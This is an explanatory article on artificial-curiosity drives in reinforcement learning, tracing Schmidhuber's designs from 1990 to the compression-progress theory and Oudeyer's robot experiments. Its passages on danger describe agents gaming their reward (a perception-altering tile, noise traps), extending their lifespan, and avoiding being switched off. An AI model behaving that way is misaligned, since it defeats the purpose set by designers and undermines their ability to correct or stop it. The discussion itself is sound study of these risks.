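# Artificial curiosity and compression progress as built-in drives of artificial general intelligence

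## What a curiosity drive is, and what it is compared with

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward an agent, a program that acts in some environment, for learning about that environment. Designers may use this reward alone or add it to a reward for some task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published such designs from 1990 on. His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) traces infants' play, science, art, music and jokes to a single drive to find regularities that the observer did not know before. Some researchers proposed making such a drive the centre of an artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn almost any task that people can. Writers on AI risk asked what a powerful machine of that sort would do to the world and its people.

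### Reward and the world model

Most curious agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the source of that number a critic, because it scores the agent's behaviour without telling the agent what it should have done instead. The agent's objective is the total over time. Schmidhuber writes it as

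u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | history up to t ]

where r is the reward at each step, T is the last step of the agent's life, and E is the expected value, an average over everything the environment might do, weighted by probability. Many designs also discount later rewards so that near ones count for more. A policy is a rule that turns a history into a choice of action, and learning means finding a policy with a higher expected total.

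Because total reward counts, an action can be worth taking even if it earns nothing immediately. Barto's example is an early backgammon move that sets up an advance many turns later. Programs learn such moves by predicting the reward still to come and treating a rise in that prediction as a reward. Psychologists call this secondary reward, as opposed to the primary reward it predicts.

An agent that plans also needs a way to predict what its actions will do. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for learned simulators, video generators and much else. In the narrower sense that matters for curiosity, a world model is the part of an agent that predicts what the agent will observe, given what it has observed and done. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*,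 tentatively trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting.

Schmidhuber splits the reward into an external part and an intrinsic part, and the simplest way to combine them is to add them. External reward comes from outside the agent's learning machinery and reflects what its designers want, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall or a bonus for reaching a place that a teacher chose. Intrinsic reward, or curiosity reward, is a number the agent computes from its own learning. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a design for robot vehicles that explore unfamiliar surroundings, uses this sum. Its intrinsic part measures how much each new observation changes the world model's estimate of the situation, and a scaling factor sets the weight of that part relative to the task reward.

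Something "outside the learning machinery" can still be inside the robot. Barto points out that a reinforcement learning agent is only one component of an animal or machine, so a gauge reporting a full battery is part of the agent's environment even though both are inside the same casing. He doubts that the two kinds of reward divide cleanly. Surprise depends on both the agent's memory and the object that causes it, and in animals both kinds of reward exist because they helped ancestors to reproduce, though eating did so more directly and reliably than play. The distinction is still useful for artificial agents if it is based on whether the reward measures the state of something the designers care about or a change in the agent's own knowledge.

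Designers have measured that change in several ways. Keller and colleagues count any reward for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress as curiosity. Prediction error is the gap between what the world model predicted and what the agent observed. Learning progress is the fall in that gap as the model improves. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives a toy example in which these two rewards lead to different behavior. An environment contains red boxes, each with a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, each with a generator of white noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress soon finds the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. An agent rewarded for prediction error does best at the blue boxes, where its predictions will always fail (the noise trap). *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes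 agents rewarded for prediction error as doing no better than random ones when parts of the environment are very noisy.

### Prediction and compression

Schmidhuber can treat a world model that predicts and one that compresses as interchangeable because the two are nearly the same thing. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p. For example, a sequence might contain 1,000 symbols, each 0 or 1, with 90 per cent zeros in no particular order. A program that gives each symbol a probability of one half needs one bit per symbol, or 1,000 bits in all. A program that gives zeros a probability of 0.9 needs 0.15 bits for each zero and 3.32 bits for each one. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per symbol, so the whole sequence fits into about 470 bits plus the few needed to record the proportion of zeros.

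A single symbol cannot take up 0.15 of a bit on a disk, so arithmetic coding turns the whole sequence into one number. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, and for each symbol it keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to the probability the model gave that symbol. Likely symbols narrow the interval only slightly, and it takes few digits to specify a number inside a wide interval. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that any compressor can also be used as a predictor, because the symbol that would lengthen the compressed file least is the most likely to come next.

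The example also shows how to measure learning progress in bits. Suppose the program first guesses that 70 per cent of the symbols are zeros. The code length falls from 1,000 bits to about 637. When the program corrects its guess to 90 per cent, the length falls by roughly another 168 bits. After that the savings stop, although the program still fails to predict most of the ones. A reward for compression progress depends on the bits saved, so it stops too, even though the prediction error never reaches zero.

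Delétang and colleagues tested the equivalence between prediction and compression on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. The standard formats designed for images and sound did worse, with PNG reaching 58.5 per cent and FLAC 30.3 per cent. They note that training a language model in the usual way already amounts to training a compressor. However, these figures leave out the size of the model itself. When Delétang and colleagues included it for a smaller model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the total for a gigabyte of data was more than fourteen times the original size. The compressor's length matters for a curious agent too, because if it did not count, the agent could store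 its entire history inside the compressor and appear to have understood everything.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it, so it measures how far the data can be compressed. A million zeros have a very low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have one close to a million bits. The digits of π look random if one only counts how often digits follow one another, but a short program generates all of them. No general method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data. One can only approach the true value from above by finding shorter programs, so a real compressor always misses some regularities.

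AIXI, proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000, is an ideal reinforcement learning agent built on Kolmogorov complexity. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of description halves the weight. After every observation, it shifts weight towards the environments in which that observation was likely. It then considers the possible sequences of actions and observations and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because K cannot be computed and there are infinitely many environments to consider. Theorists can still use it to study what a pure reward-seeker would do with unlimited computing power. They can also replace the reward with information about the environment, which gives the knowledge-seeking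 agents, the formal agents most similar to a curious machine.

### Curiosity as an end and as a means

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In Barto's terms, a final goal corresponds to primary reward, and an instrumental goal resembles secondary reward. Curiosity can be either kind of goal. A robot rewarded only for delivering parcels may spend a morning exploring a new building because knowing the corridors will help it deliver more parcels. An observer that morning may be unable to distinguish it from a robot rewarded for mapping.

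Schmidhuber grants that an agent as general as AIXI would discover curiosity for itself to the extent that curiosity was useful. He would still build it in because real machines have limited computing power, external rewards are often rare, and an agent might need an enormous amount of computation to work out from scratch that exploration is useful. He acknowledges that this assumes a better understanding of the past can only help, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent.

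In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied how much a capable agent must learn about its world. They considered an agent that can reach a wide range of goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and whose chance of success on each is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible. They proved that one can reconstruct the probabilities that govern the agent's environment from its choices alone, and that the error shrinks as n grows. Suppose an action has an even chance of leading to a certain state. If the agent performs optimally on goals of up to 51 steps, its choices reveal that probability to within 0.1. If it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the margin widens to about 0.14. The guarantee does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results.

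The proof assumes that the agent fully observes a finite environment with unchanging rules and can get from any state to any other. It covers what a competent agent knows, but not how the agent acquired that knowledge. A machine might get its whole world model from data its designers supplied and never explore. So the theorem shows that general competence requires knowledge, but not that every competent agent will seek more of it.

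In practice, the two kinds of curiosity stop at different points. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran small, computable variants of AIXI in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid with one reward dispenser. An agent whose model allowed for only one dispenser had no reason to explore once it had found it. Another agent's model allowed any tile to hold a dispenser, regardless of what the other tiles held, and it kept exploring after finding the only one. Both agents sought only external reward, so they explored only as long as they expected exploration to bring more of it. Aslanides also reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that AIXI itself can stop exploring too early and settle on a policy that further exploration would have improved. An agent with curiosity as its final goal has no such reason to stop while anything remains to learn.

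Designers may give a robot curiosity only because they hope it will make the robot better at its job, much as evolution, on Barto's account, made play rewarding because of what young animals learn from it. The robot still treats exploring as an end in itself, and if exploring no longer helps with the job, the intrinsic reward gives it no reason to do the job instead.

### What "dangerous" means here

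The central question is whether an agent with such an open-ended drive is more or less dangerous than one with a fixed external goal. A fixed external goal is a final goal about the state of the world, such as keeping a warehouse stocked, that designers set and learning doesn't change. It differs from external reward, which in this example would be a number that a sensor or person sends when the shelves look full. An agent that maximises that number may find ways to raise it without filling the shelves. The word "dangerous" is also too coarse to answer the question, because it covers at least four different things, and a drive might be safe in one respect and bad in another.

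One problem is an unwanted maximum. For any given reward, some behaviour earns the highest total, and a strong enough optimiser will tend towards it whether or not the designers thought of it. The noise trap is a harmless example. When Aslanides placed a source of noise in the maze, agents that earned reward for improbable observations became "hooked" on it and stopped exploring. Any proposed drive should be checked for the easiest behaviour that scores well, and so should a carelessly specified fixed goal.

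A curiosity drive can also be compared with other goals by how strongly it leads an agent to seek resources and survival. Schmidhuber notes that the objective u(t) takes into account the agent's expected remaining lifespan and the possibility of extending it through suitable actions. The agent therefore has a reason to extend its life whether its reward is intrinsic or external, provided it expects the coming steps to bring more gain than loss. Several writers on AI risk argue that most goals require resources, so the comparison is about whether learning requires more energy, machinery and time than a fixed goal does, and whether that demand ever levels off.

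Self-deception mainly threatens the agent's usefulness, though an agent might also defend the means of its deception. In another of Aslanides' experiments, the maze contained a tile that altered the agent's perceptions so that everything it observed carried the maximum reward. The agent searched normally for the dispenser until the tile came within the six steps it could plan ahead. It then went straight to the tile, and afterwards no action was better than any other. That agent sought external reward, whereas a curious agent might gain little from the tile, because it would soon have nothing left to learn from a constant stream of identical observations. It might, however, gain a great deal from a device that produced an endless supply of easy new patterns.

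The drive's effect on the people the agent studies is the hardest of the four to put into a formula. People are complicated and respond to experiments, which could make them worth keeping or worth interfering with, and by Schmidhuber's account a curious agent gets bored with whatever it can already predict. None of the intrinsic rewards described above refers to anyone's welfare. A fixed external goal can include welfare if the designers know how to specify it; otherwise people count only as help or hindrance. Barto, who mentions science fiction's warnings about autonomous robots, hopes for intrinsic motivations "carefully crafted to embody desirable standards", which would have to be added to curiosity.

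## The first curious agents, 1990 to 2007

The earliest curious agents ran in small simulated worlds or, in one case, inside a toy robot dog. None could have done much harm. They are still relevant to the question of danger because the easiest way to earn the reward was sometimes not what the designers intended, and later designs tried to fix flaws in earlier ones.

### 1990: reward for prediction error

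Schmidhuber built his first curious agent from two recurrent neural networks. A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, and a recurrent network feeds some of its results back into itself, so it can retain traces of earlier inputs. One of the agent's networks was the world model, whose predictions included any reward, and the other was the controller, which chose the actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes such a pair learning in parallel.

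The controller learned through the model. Because a network's output changes smoothly with its weights, the training procedure could calculate how a small change to each of the controller's weights would alter the reward that the model predicted. It then shifted every weight slightly to raise the predicted reward. A standard test for such systems is to balance a pole on a moving cart when the controller observes positions but not speeds. cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov*, a modern reconstruction of the system without curiosity, cites a success rate of 17 runs in 20 for the original, where success meant keeping the pole up for more than 1,000 steps.

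The reconstruction also shows why such an agent needs to explore. When cybertronai trained the world model only on random actions, the pole stayed up for about 150 steps however long the controller trained. The controller was steering the cart into situations that random actions had rarely produced, where the model was inaccurate. Gathering new data with the partly trained controller removed that limit on the best run, though only one of ten random starting points led to 1,000 steps.

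Curiosity sent the controller to the places where the model was still wrong. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains how the 1990 version did this. The model network had an extra output unit that learned to predict the size of the model's error. The controller treated that unit's value as one more reward and learned to raise it by the same method it used for any other. It therefore learned sequences of actions that led to wrong predictions. As the model learned from its mistakes, the error and the reward both fell, and the controller moved on to something else, a step Schmidhuber called boredom.

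The scheme works if large errors shrink over time. Schmidhuber concedes in his 2010 review that the 1990 design "implicitly and optimistically" assumed this. Where the assumption fails, the error doesn't fall, so the agent never gets bored and never moves on.

### The noise trap

To see how the two kinds of reward differ, suppose a room contains a dark corner, a screen showing white noise, and a pattern that the agent can learn. The agent visits each place three times and records its prediction error on each visit, which gives two measurements of learning progress per place.

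| Place | Error on three visits | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corner | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise screen | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

After trying every place once, an error-seeker has earned 0 in the corner, 1 at the screen and 0.8 at the pattern, so it returns to the screen. It earns 1 there on every later visit. At the pattern, where it would have learned something, it would now earn only 0.4. A progress-seeker must visit each place twice before it can measure a change in its error. By then it has earned 0.4 at the pattern and nothing elsewhere, so it returns to the pattern. If the error keeps halving, its next rewards there are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and soon it would earn more from any new pattern elsewhere.

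An error-seeker can collect an unlimited total from one screen. A progress-seeker can collect at most 0.8 from the pattern, because that was the error at the start, so it has to keep finding new things to learn.

Neither agent gains anything from staying in the dark corner. An agent that tried to minimize its error would go straight there. Schmidhuber uses this example to distinguish his designs from theories, such as Karl Friston's, in which agents act to make their observations predictable.

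The trap can also occur without true randomness. A process that is too complicated for the agent's world model, or that depends on something its sensors cannot detect, produces the same constant error. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) give the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. The bounce follows the laws of mechanics, but the robot's model never predicts it correctly because that would require exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. An error-seeking robot could therefore keep hitting the wall, and they note that such behaviour "can sometimes even be dangerous". The noise trap can thus be a physical hazard as well as a waste of time, because violent collisions are among the easiest ways for a machine to produce events that it cannot predict.

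### 1991: reward for expected improvement

Schmidhuber's remedy was to pay the controller for improvements in the world model instead of for its mistakes. The system he tested had four networks: the world model, a controller, a network that estimated the long-run value of each action, and a "confidence" network. The confidence network learned to predict how large the world model's error would be in a given situation. After every step the system adjusted this network and compared its estimate before and after the adjustment:

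r(t) = r_ext(t) + [ c(t) − c′(t) ]

Here r_ext is any external reward, c is the estimated error before the adjustment and c′ is the estimate after it. The bracket is positive when the world model has just done better than expected, because the estimate falls, and negative when it has done worse. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of these changes.

Because the sum includes negative changes, an agent loses roughly as much reward by forgetting a pattern as it gains by learning it again. If only improvements counted, it could earn reward by forgetting patterns and relearning them.

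The agent chose its actions using Q-learning, a method Christopher Watkins published in 1989. Q-learning stores a value Q for every pair of situation and action. After each step, it moves the value for the pair just experienced towards the reward received plus the value of the best action in the next situation. The value of a rewarding place therefore spreads backwards to the actions that lead to it. A curious agent can then walk through a corridor where it learns nothing to reach a room where it will learn a lot.

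Schmidhuber also proposed a version that replaces the confidence network with a network that learns to predict how each observation will change the world model's output. Suppose the model's output for a noisy input is 0.5, and the true value is 1 or 0 with equal chance. Observing a 1 raises the output slightly and observing a 0 lowers it by the same amount, so the average change is zero. If there is still a regularity to learn, most of the changes are in the same direction and the average change is large. The agent's reward is the size of the predicted average change, so it gets no reward for noise once the network has seen enough of it.

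Reiner Wahnsiedler tested the confidence version in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly determined by the agent's actions. The world model's squared error on the reactions that followed a rule fell up to ten times faster with curiosity than with random exploration. The curious agent concentrated on states where the model could still improve, while random search spent much of its time where no improvement was possible. Random search is a weak baseline, though, and the tenfold speedup is the best case, not an average.

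Oudeyer and colleagues later objected to measuring progress from a single experience. They argued that chance could dominate the difference between the error just before and just after one observation, and that the method would fail with a learner that memorises an example at once. Schmidhuber replied that the 1991 system was designed to handle such fluctuations, since in a random state the small changes cancel out.

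Rewarding learning progress removes the appeal of noise only if rises in error are counted against falls. cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, a modern simulation inspired by the 1991 work, gave an agent a choice between a predictable region, a random one and one with 128 facts to learn. The learnable region received 43 per cent of 5,000 visits, the random region 33 per cent and the predictable one 24 per cent, and the order was the same in all ten runs. This agent's reward counted falls in error and ignored rises. If the measured error on noise goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and back to 1.0, the true progress is zero, but an agent that counts only the fall records 0.2. A reward for learning progress therefore weakens the pull of noise, but how much depends on how carefully progress is measured.

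### 1995: reward for information gain

Squared error is a crude measure of what a model has learned in a partly random world, because it stays high even when the model has every probability right. In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) therefore measured how much each observation changed the agent's probability estimates.

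Their agent keeps counts. For each state and action, it records how often it has tried the action there and how often each next state followed. Dividing the one by the other gives its estimated probability p for that next state. After an observation the estimates shift slightly, and one way to measure the shift is the relative entropy between the new estimates and the old:

D(t) = Σ_k p_k(t+1) · ln [ p_k(t+1) / p_k(t) ]

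The sum runs over all possible next states k. D is the information gain, which the agent receives as reward. In terms of compression, it is the average extra code length per outcome that the agent would need if it kept using the old probabilities and the new ones were right. The natural logarithm gives D in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

If an action has led twice to state A and twice to state B, both estimates are 0.5. If the fifth trial leads to A, the estimates become 0.6 and 0.4, and the gain is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02 nats. After 100 evenly divided trials, the outcome is just as unpredictable, but one more result shifts the estimates by only half a percentage point. The gain is then about 0.00005 nats, some 400 times less, so the agent gets almost no reward.

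The formula needs a special rule for outcomes the agent has never seen, because it divides by their old probability, which is zero. Storck and colleagues left these terms out of the sum. As a result, if an action has led to A four times and then leads to B for the first time, the sum is 0.8 × ln 0.8, or about −0.18, so the agent loses reward for a real discovery. The researchers also tried two simpler measures, the total absolute change in the probabilities and the absolute change in their entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. Both worked better than the others in the small test world, and the published figures come from them.

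That world had ten states and ten actions. In nine of the states, nine actions did nothing and the tenth moved the agent to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to one of the ten states at random. Nearly everything there was to learn was therefore the probabilities of the random moves from the last state.

The curious agents did worse than random exploration at first because Q-learning needed time to learn where information could be gained. After 1,024 steps, the error in their estimates, measured as total relative entropy, was 65 to 68, compared with 3 for an agent acting at random. By 16,384 steps their estimates were more accurate than the random agent's, and after 262,144 steps their error was 0.35, compared with 1.07.

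The gap was much wider in a larger world of the same design, with 100 states and 100 actions. The true entropies of all the transitions added up to 460.5 nats. The random agent needed 1.6 billion steps to reach an estimate of 459, about sixty times as many as the curious agent's 26 million. The layout explains most of the difference. From the random state, an agent lands on average about 50 states away. An agent that knows the way needs about 50 steps to return, while one that picks among the 100 actions at random needs about 100 tries for each move, or about 5,000 steps.

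The result complicates the lesson of the noise screen. The 1995 agent went quickly to the most random place in its world and stayed there for a long time, because it had 10,000 probabilities to estimate there. Unlike an agent rewarded for prediction error, it received less reward with every visit. Even so, an observer could confuse the two for millions of steps, and a designer who wanted the agent elsewhere would have had to wait. What such an agent will explore depends on how many of its estimates are still uncertain, so guessing what counts as "noise" is a poor way to predict it.

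In 2005, Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti used a quantity formally identical to this measure to explain where people look in a scene. Schmidhuber reports that it accounted for certain patterns of attention better than some earlier approaches.

An agent that only counts cannot find a regularity like the one behind the digits of π, however much experience it has. To find such regularities, an agent must be able to write and test programs.

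### 1997 to 2002: two modules that bet against each other

Schmidhuber's next design split the agent into two modules of equal standing, the "left brain" and the "right brain". Both built programs in a general-purpose programming language. These programs could move the agent, compute with stored numbers or change how the module chose instructions. The agent's memory counted as part of its environment, so an experiment could be about the outside world or the result of a calculation.

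*Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) describes how the modules earned their reward. One module proposes an experiment in the form of a program and bets on its outcome. The other can decline the bet or accept it by making the opposite prediction. If it accepts, the agent runs the program and checks the result, and the winner receives the loser's stake. A reinforcement learning method then adjusts each module to favour whatever has won it the most.

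Under these rules, a module gains from a regularity that it can already predict and its opponent cannot. As the opponent learns from its losses, these gains stop and the modules need a new experiment. The standard for what counts as new therefore rises with the agent's knowledge, and no separate network has to estimate progress. A bet on noise, such as a coin toss, brings no gain on average because each module wins half the time, and running the program uses up time in which the module could have won something else. Familiar facts bring no gain either, since a module that can predict the outcome will not bet against it.

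The other advance was to take the amount of computation into account. In the 1991 and 1995 designs, the controller's reward ignored how much work it took to learn something. In this design, every instruction lengthened the time over which a module had to earn its reward, so discoveries that needed little computation came before those that needed more.

In experiments with and without external reward, the system went through several stages. The instructions it used most often changed from stage to stage, and it reused simple programs inside more complex ones. Schmidhuber considers many of its components worth keeping, but thinks a future version should have a more powerful method for maximising the reward.

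This system and all its predecessors also had a subtler weakness. They measured improvement only on recent observations, because testing a model on the agent's entire past takes longer as the record grows. A network that adapts to new data may get worse at predicting older data, and a measure based on recent errors will count only the improvement. Schmidhuber acknowledged the problem in 2006, and his general theory of compression progress was meant to remove it by comparing the old and new models on the same complete history.

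The betting scheme also makes it harder to identify the agent's overall goal. Whatever one module wins the other loses, so their intrinsic rewards always add up to zero. Exploration comes from the contest between them, and no single number measures how well the agent is satisfying its curiosity. This is a disadvantage when trying to predict the behaviour of a much stronger system. With the earlier designs, one could at least ask which behaviour earned the highest total reward.

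### 2007: a robot on a play mat

By the early 2000s, other groups were also working on curiosity, and there was a new reason to study it in robotics, since engineers cannot write a separate reward for each of the thousands of skills a robot is meant to learn. Psychologists had long distinguished activities that people pursue for their own sake from those they pursue for a result. In papers from 2004 and 2005, Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and colleagues brought this distinction into machine learning as "intrinsically motivated" reinforcement learning, a term still in use. Their agents learned reusable skills, each with its own subgoal, but as Schmidhuber points out, the reward was again the prediction error itself, which has the weakness he had identified in 1991.

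Oudeyer and colleagues wanted a reward for progress that would work on a real robot, which never encounters exactly the same situation twice. Comparing the robot's recent errors with its slightly earlier ones fails to measure progress once the robot can do more than one thing. Suppose its average error is 0.9 while it tries to grip a ball and 0.1 while it looks at a wall. When it turns from the ball to the wall, its error drops by 0.8 and it receives a large reward, although it has learned nothing. They warn that a robot with this reward will tend to jump from one activity to another. As in the noise trap, the reward encourages behavior its designers did not intend, even though this one was meant to measure progress.

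Their solution, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares like with like. The robot stores every experience as a list of numbers: what its sensors registered, what it did and what happened next. All experiences begin in one region. When a region has collected too many of them (250 in their example), the program cuts it in two at the value of one sensor or motor setting, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Every region has its own small predictor and its own record of errors. Learning progress in a region is then

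L = (average error up to 15 visits ago) − (average error up to now)

where both averages cover about 25 visits to that region, which smooths out chance variations. The robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region to which each belongs, and picks the action whose region has the highest L. A fixed share of the time, typically 35 per cent, it acts at random, so that it can notice when a neglected region becomes learnable.

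They first tested the method in simulation. A two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to the sounds the robot made. At some pitches the toy moved at random. At others it stopped, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. At the rest it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. The robot began by making all kinds of sounds, and after about 250 steps concentrated on those that made the toy jump to it, which was the easiest effect to learn. Once it could predict that effect, it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy and experimented with its wheels. It seldom returned to the sounds that made the toy move at random.

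Over 100 runs, the curious robot learned the effects of its wheels about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random, and ended with a slightly smaller error. An error-seeking robot spent its time in the wrong places. For roughly the first 3,000 steps, however, the random robot learned about the wheels fastest, because the curious robot was still working on the easy effect. The curious robot chose what to work on according to its own rate of learning, without using the experimenters' idea of what was interesting.

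The main experiment used a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could hit. The robot could not walk. Five numbers controlled its actions: two for the direction of its head, two for the angle and strength of a blow with its leg, and one for how far it crouched to bite. Three sensors reported whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had no information about how its actions and sensor readings were connected, such as the fact that it had to face the toy to detect that a blow had set it swinging.

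In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the behaviours appeared in this order:

1. random actions of every kind, almost all without effect;
2. looking around, with no biting or hitting;
3. biting in all directions, mostly at nothing;
4. hitting in all directions, again without aiming at a toy;
5. looking closely at the area around one object;
6. biting the toy that could be bitten;
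7. hitting the toy that could be hit, and watching it swing.

Looking takes two control numbers, biting three and hitting four, so the robot had moved from simpler actions to more complex ones. It had also tried each action aimlessly before applying it to the right object, and nobody had programmed either progression.

A run on the real robot took most of a day, so to find out how typical the order was, they trained a simulation on several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran the experiment 200 times. The full progression, from looking to aimless and then successful biting and hitting, appeared in 34 per cent of runs, which they consider high given how many orders were possible. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of repeated successful hitting in 78 per cent. In some runs it mastered hitting before anything else. A designer could therefore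 have predicted with confidence that the robot would learn to bite, but not when it would do so or whether it would learn to hit.

The robot's sensor for swinging objects also responded when somebody walked past the mat. Because the robot had only three on-off sensors, a passer-by and a toy produced the same signal in its data, and either would have attracted it to the extent that its predictions about the signal were improving. Better sensors would let a robot tell people from toys, but its reward would still depend only on how fast it was learning about them.

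Schmidhuber objected that the method looks only one step ahead, so a small gain now outweighs any number of large gains later. Unlike the 1991 agent, this robot could not cross a dull corridor to reach an interesting room. Oudeyer and colleagues had limited it to one step to keep the results easy to interpret, and the toys on the mat came to rest between actions, so no planning was necessary. They also wrote that earlier researchers had studied only whether curiosity speeds up learning, and not the stages an agent goes through. This is true of the 1991 paper but not of Schmidhuber's work on the betting modules, whose successive stages he had already plotted in a similar way.

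The play mat experiment provides only limited evidence about danger because the robot's horizon is short. A robot that compares only its next actions cannot acquire a tool today to learn more next week, or avoid being switched off because it would miss later discoveries. The designs with Q-learning could in principle learn such behavior, but their environments contained no tools or off switch.

### What curiosity did to external reward

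Designers usually want a curious agent to do something useful as well. Schmidhuber wrote in 2006 that experiments on his earlier designs had shown that a curiosity reward can speed up the collection of external reward. This is because an agent that acts at random may almost never find rare external rewards, while a curious agent explores more of its environment and builds a model that later helps it return to them.

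The original papers contain less evidence than that summary suggests. The figures in the 1991 conference paper and the tables in the 1995 paper concern the quality of the world model. For external reward, Storck and colleagues refer to additional experiments in a separate report by Storck. Exploration helped the agent collect external reward sooner in one environment and slowed it down in another. They add that one can always construct an environment in which exploration does harm, and they leave the best balance between exploring and exploiting as an open problem. Schmidhuber repeated the concession in 2010, writing that "curiosity can indeed kill the cat".

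The harm comes from adding the two rewards together. If an agent can earn 0.1 per step by doing its job and 0.3 per step by studying something new in another room, it will leave the job. If the intrinsic reward is for learning progress, the 0.3 declines as the agent learns, and the job becomes the better choice once it falls below 0.1, unless the agent can find something else new to study. If the reward is for prediction error and the other room contains a screen of random noise, the agent never returns to the job, because the noise stays unpredictable. Designers can reduce the weight of the curiosity reward, but if they set it too low, they lose the exploration they added it for. The right weight depends on how much there is to learn in the environment, which they may not know in advance.

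## Compression progress as the main drive of a general intelligence

Between 2006 and 2010, Schmidhuber turned his early designs into a general theory of curious agents. It specifies what such an agent should maximise and lets designers choose the compressor and the reinforcement learning method. He intended the curiosity drive to do more than aid exploration, as an agent could run on it with no external reward.

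### The four steps

The agent consists of a compressor that learns and a controller that acts. Schmidhuber describes their work in four steps.

1. Store everything. The agent keeps the raw record of all its observations, actions and rewards, because it has no other basis for knowledge. Schmidhuber argues that this is feasible even for a brain. If half of a person's 10¹⁴ or so synapses stored raw data at 6 bits each, they could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of a long life, roughly the data rate of a film.
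2. Improve the compressor. A learning algorithm searches the stored history for regularities and tries to find a shorter program that reproduces all of it exactly.
3. Reward the bits saved. When a new compressor stores the history in fewer bits than the old one, the controller receives an intrinsic reward in proportion to the difference.
4. Maximise that reward. The controller learns to choose actions that lead to data the compressor cannot shorten yet but soon will.

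Testing a compressor on a lifetime of data takes a long time, so the compressor works in the background while the controller keeps acting, or perhaps while the robot "sleeps". A robot that knocks over a jar in the morning may receive the reward for it at night, and the controller must work out which of the day's actions earned it. Schmidhuber concedes that this puts a heavy burden on the learning method.

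### Interestingness as a rate of change

In his 2010 review, Schmidhuber defines the beauty B of some data D, for an observer O at time t, as the negative of the number of bits that the observer needs to encode D. Fewer bits mean more beauty. (The 2008 text leaves out the minus sign, which would make the longest description the most beautiful.) Interestingness is the first derivative of beauty:

I(D, O(t)) = ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

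Data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting only while the observer keeps finding shorter descriptions. A mathematician may find a short proof beautiful for decades after it has stopped being interesting. Beauty and interest both depend on what the observer already knows.

A computer works in discrete steps, so the derivative becomes a difference:

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

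Here h is the history, p_old and p_new are the compressors before and after learning, and C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to store the history with compressor p, including the length of p.

Suppose a robot's history takes up 700,000 bits. The compressor then learns the layout of the room, and the same history fits into 640,000 bits, so the reward is 60,000. A refinement brings it down to 638,000 bits, for a reward of 2,000. After that, the compressor finds no way to shorten the history further, and the reward is 0.

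Schmidhuber mentions "at least two ways of having fun" for an agent rewarded for compression progress. The agent can run a learning algorithm on the data it already has, which takes only computing time, or it can act on the world to produce new data and learn from those. It must eventually act to keep earning reward, because the total reward from a fixed history can never exceed the difference between the history's first compressed length and its Kolmogorov complexity.

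New data remove that ceiling. If the robot makes observations that take up another 50,000 bits, its history grows to 688,000. If it later compresses this to 668,000, it earns another 20,000, for a total of 82,000. This total equals the 750,000 bits its data took up on arrival minus the 668,000 they take up at the end. The same accounting applies to any such agent, as long as losses count as negative rewards. The agent therefore earns the most from data that take many bits to store at first and few later. A critic objected in 2009 that encrypted messages whose key turns up afterwards fit that description perfectly.

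### Testing both compressors on the same history

The formula works only if both compressors are tested on the same data. If the robot compared its 688,000 bits after the new observations with the 638,000 before them, it would seem to lose 50,000 bits just by observing, and could avoid such losses by not observing. Testing both compressors on the same history prevents this. It also detects forgetting, which the earlier designs could miss. A new compressor that saves 5,000 bits on today's data but needs 8,000 more for last year's earns −3,000.

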